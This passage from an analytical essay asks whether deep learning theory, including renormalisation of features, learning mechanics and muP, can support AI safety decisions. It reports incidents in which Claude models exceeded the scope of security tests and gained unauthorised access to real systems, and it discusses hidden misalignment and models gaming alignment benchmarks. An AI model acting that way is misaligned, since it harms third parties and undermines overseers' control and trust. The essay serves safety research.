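| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.810 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.656 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.430 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.185 | 0.0131 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.034 | 0.0177 |

The correlation falls because the remaining neighbours are further apart in the original chain. The field grows because each spin that drops out passes some of its bias on to its neighbours. After five steps, the spins are almost independent, in a field about 18 times stronger than the original. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under this procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks. It would be a mistake to discard whatever looks small at the start, because the original field gives a single spin an average value of only 0.001 but produces an average of 0.019 in the full chain.

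On a two-dimensional grid, however, removing spins in the same way makes the exact description more complicated, because it creates direct links between distant spins. Physicists then have to group the spins differently or accept an approximation.

### Renormalising a trained network

The layer-by-layer recursions for random networks resemble renormalisation, with layers in place of distances. Greenspan and colleagues want to apply similar ideas to the features of trained networks. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. As the dictionary gets larger, a general "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Researchers currently choose the dictionary's size, and therefore how finely to divide the features. Greenspan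 and colleagues would like the division to stop at the finest detail the network has learned.

The proposed scheme takes a set of candidate features, a cutoff between coarse and fine ones, and a behaviour to preserve within a stated margin of error. It returns a smaller set of features, ranked by their influence on the behaviour, and an upper bound on the effect of the discarded features. In the simplest version, the features are eigenvectors of a kernel, and the scheme drops those with small eigenvalues.

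For safety, proponents most want a property they call separation of scales. It would guarantee that changes confined to the discarded features, even rare and catastrophic ones, could not alter the chosen behaviour by more than a known amount. An auditor could then safely ignore those features. Current interpretability tools offer no such guarantee.

Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. They expect rigorous guarantees to come first in toy models, under restricted conditions, and say it is still an open question which of the physicists' techniques will carry over. One obstacle is that renormalisation usually relies on interactions being local, and a network has no obvious notion of distance. In a transformer, for example, attention can directly connect any two positions in a text.

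So far this is a research agenda with little evidence that it will work on large models. Gaps between the large and small eigenvalues of kernels suggest that many directions are unimportant in trained networks. Berman and others have also used renormalisation to improve on the predictions of infinite-width theory for handwritten digits. But networks can classify digits without much feature learning, so this success may not extend to harder tasks.

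### Rare features and average importance

Ranking features by their eigenvalues can also understate the importance of rare features, because an eigenvalue measures importance on average. Suppose a network's output normally has a variance of 1, and one feature is active on only one input in a million, where it shifts the output by 10. This feature adds only 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001 to the variance. A tool that keeps 99.9% of the variance could discard it, although it largely determines the output on the inputs where it is active.

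A limit on the variance still gives some guarantee. By Chebyshev's inequality, a discarded part with a variance of 0.0001 and a mean near zero can shift the output by 10 or more on at most about one input in a million. But a model that answers a billion queries a day could then fail a thousand times a day. Ruling this out requires a limit on how far the discarded features can move the output on any input. Greenspan and colleagues think the probabilistic guarantee is reasonably achievable and describe the stricter one as an ideal.

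Ranking features by their effect on the dangerous behaviour might work better. The agenda allows this because it defines relevance relative to a chosen behaviour, so a feature can be irrelevant to predicting the next word but relevant to deception. However, the auditor would then need a way to measure deception before deciding which features to keep, and finding one is a large part of the problem interpretability is supposed to solve.

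### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues have a wider theory in mind, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Nobody can write a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats by their pixels, let alone one for detecting deception. They therefore expect the theory to help safety partly by supporting interpretability. They also argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

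Interpretability researchers could use the theory to explain how the mechanisms they find in trained networks develop, and to test the assumptions behind their search for them. They commonly assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that each feature occupies a particular part of the network, that few features matter for any one input, and that complex features are built from simpler ones.

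Small models show why the second assumption needs testing. A search for individual neurons would have worked in the parity experiments of Göring and colleagues, where a few neurons specialised, but it could fail in the exactly solved linear network, where the same function can be spread over all the neurons. A theory that could predict which case applies to a particular layer of a large model would save interpretability researchers a lot of effort, but no current theory can do this for a language model.

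Simon and colleagues say they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. This makes sense for a science of learning, since classical bounds fail to explain why deep networks work as well as they do, but it is a drawback for safety, where the worst cases matter most. They also list a formal definition of a feature among the problems they hope to solve in the next decade, so safety applications that need one may have to wait.

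They also answer the objection that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. They argue that human overseers will need a theory they can follow, unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves. This is a good argument for explaining a theory clearly, whoever discovers it, but it doesn't show that this particular theory will be useful to the overseers.

### The sceptics

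*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts an earlier verdict. Its author had just reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues and doubted the stronger versions of its claims. The author had also thought muP was the isolated achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but learned that it grew out of earlier work on how signals travel through random networks. Researchers in the field had therefore been building on one another's results and making predictions that were confirmed in practice. The author now recommends this work to mathematically inclined newcomers who ask what to study.

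The author remained unconvinced that the theory helps much with safety. In the comments, a reader wrote that muP might be handy for choosing hyperparameters but seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, because it only keeps activations at a stable size. That description leaves out that muP also keeps features changing at any width. The author still agreed with the reader's conclusion, except that muP might discourage researchers from using networks with frozen kernels as toy models, which the author suspected they weren't doing anyway.

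The sceptics seem to be right about muP. It is an engineering method for scaling up training, and a developer can follow its rules perfectly and still train a dangerous model. However, its success is a reason to take the underlying theory seriously when it is applied to other questions.

### What a safety decision needs

A forecast would have to predict behaviour like that seen in recent incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's AI models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If we treat the runs as independent, the true rate for this model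 in this setting was probably between 11% and 35%.

A forecast of that rate would have to apply to one particular model, but most of the theory predicts averages over networks, and ARC's estimators work mainly on untrained networks.

The forecast would also have to be about a named behaviour. A kernel only relates pairs of inputs, whereas "going beyond the scope of the test" is a judgement about a long series of actions and their consequences. To get from a kernel to a forecast of that behaviour, someone would have to specify which series of actions count as that behaviour and add up their probabilities. The fine-tuning formulas come closest to this because they apply to the probability of a chosen answer, but experiments have mostly confirmed only whether that probability rises or falls.

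Changes of setting also make prediction difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Kim could predict errors on shifted inputs in random-feature models because the shifted population was known, whereas the people running these tests did not know that the setting had changed.

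It is hard to say how rare these incidents were, because the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found the first three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same three and one more, or one per 120 million. Anyone using a theory that averages over inputs would also have to choose a population before calculating any number.

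Adversarial inputs, chosen to cause a failure, are harder still. Suppose that a small change δ to an input with d numbers changes the output by w · δ, where w is the gradient. If δ has length r and a random direction, the output typically changes by |w|r/√d. An attacker who knows w can choose the direction that changes it by |w|r. When d = 10,000, the attacker's change is 100 times larger than the typical one, so a prediction accurate for typical inputs may be of little use against an attack.

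### What these decisions rest on now

Developers currently make these decisions from tests, past experience and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a detailed example, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The argument about unnoticed misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company trained its current models, and tests of their alignment. None of the report's main claims is a prediction from a mathematical theory of learning.

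Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

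If risk is low mainly because models' capabilities are limited, it will not stay low as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of losing control of AI is nascent and has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

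A theory that could use a model's training set-up to predict what it learns would help Anthropic assess whether training could have produced hidden misalignment, a question it now has to answer by judgement. But perturbative field theory can't yet forecast specific behaviours of a trained language model, so it should carry no weight as a forecast of them in release decisions.

### Indirect uses

The theory may be more useful for improving the experiments on which safety arguments rely, for example by helping researchers choose toy models. Researchers often study how a harmful tendency develops by training a small network. If training is lazy, the small network may be a poor guide to how a large model acquires new features. The theory identifies the output scale that controls whether training is lazy, and researchers can check the result by comparing the kernel before and after training. This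 advice has strong evidence behind it and takes little effort to follow. In the dispute over their book, Roberts and Yaida made the related argument that even people who reject the NTK parameterisation could learn general principles from a solvable model of feature learning.

Another use is deciding when results from small models apply to large ones. In Yaida's family of scaling rules, the strength of feature learning is L/n^(1−s). With s = 0.5 and a fixed depth, making a network 16 times wider makes feature learning four times weaker. A researcher who saw a harmful tendency fade in wider models might conclude that scale makes models safer, when the wider models had only learned fewer new features. Training every model in the series under muP would remove this source of confusion. The width experiments support the approach for average losses and for the scores of individual predictions, but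 it may not work as well for rare behaviours.

One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Rubin and colleagues studied a mathematical example, a phase transition that a smooth curve fitted to the results below the threshold would have missed. They could calculate the threshold because they knew the feature in advance. For a large model, researchers can currently use the theory only to warn that such jumps are possible.

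The theory can also help estimate how much a result depends on the random seed. This matters when a developer relies on experience with earlier models, or retrains a model and hopes that the old safety tests still apply. Suppose that five networks of width 500 have failure rates with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the variance is inversely proportional to width, networks of width 2,000 should have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The 4-point estimate is uncertain by about a third because it comes from only five networks, so the prediction is rough but still useful.

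Calculating the variance from first principles would take far too much computation for a large model, so developers would have to measure it in small models and use the theory only to extrapolate. The evidence for the 1/n rule comes from kernels and predictions on ordinary test data. Networks trained from different seeds can differ much more on unfamiliar inputs, as Ginjala and colleagues found for speech recognition. A developer should therefore check the rule at several widths on the behaviour in question before relying on it.
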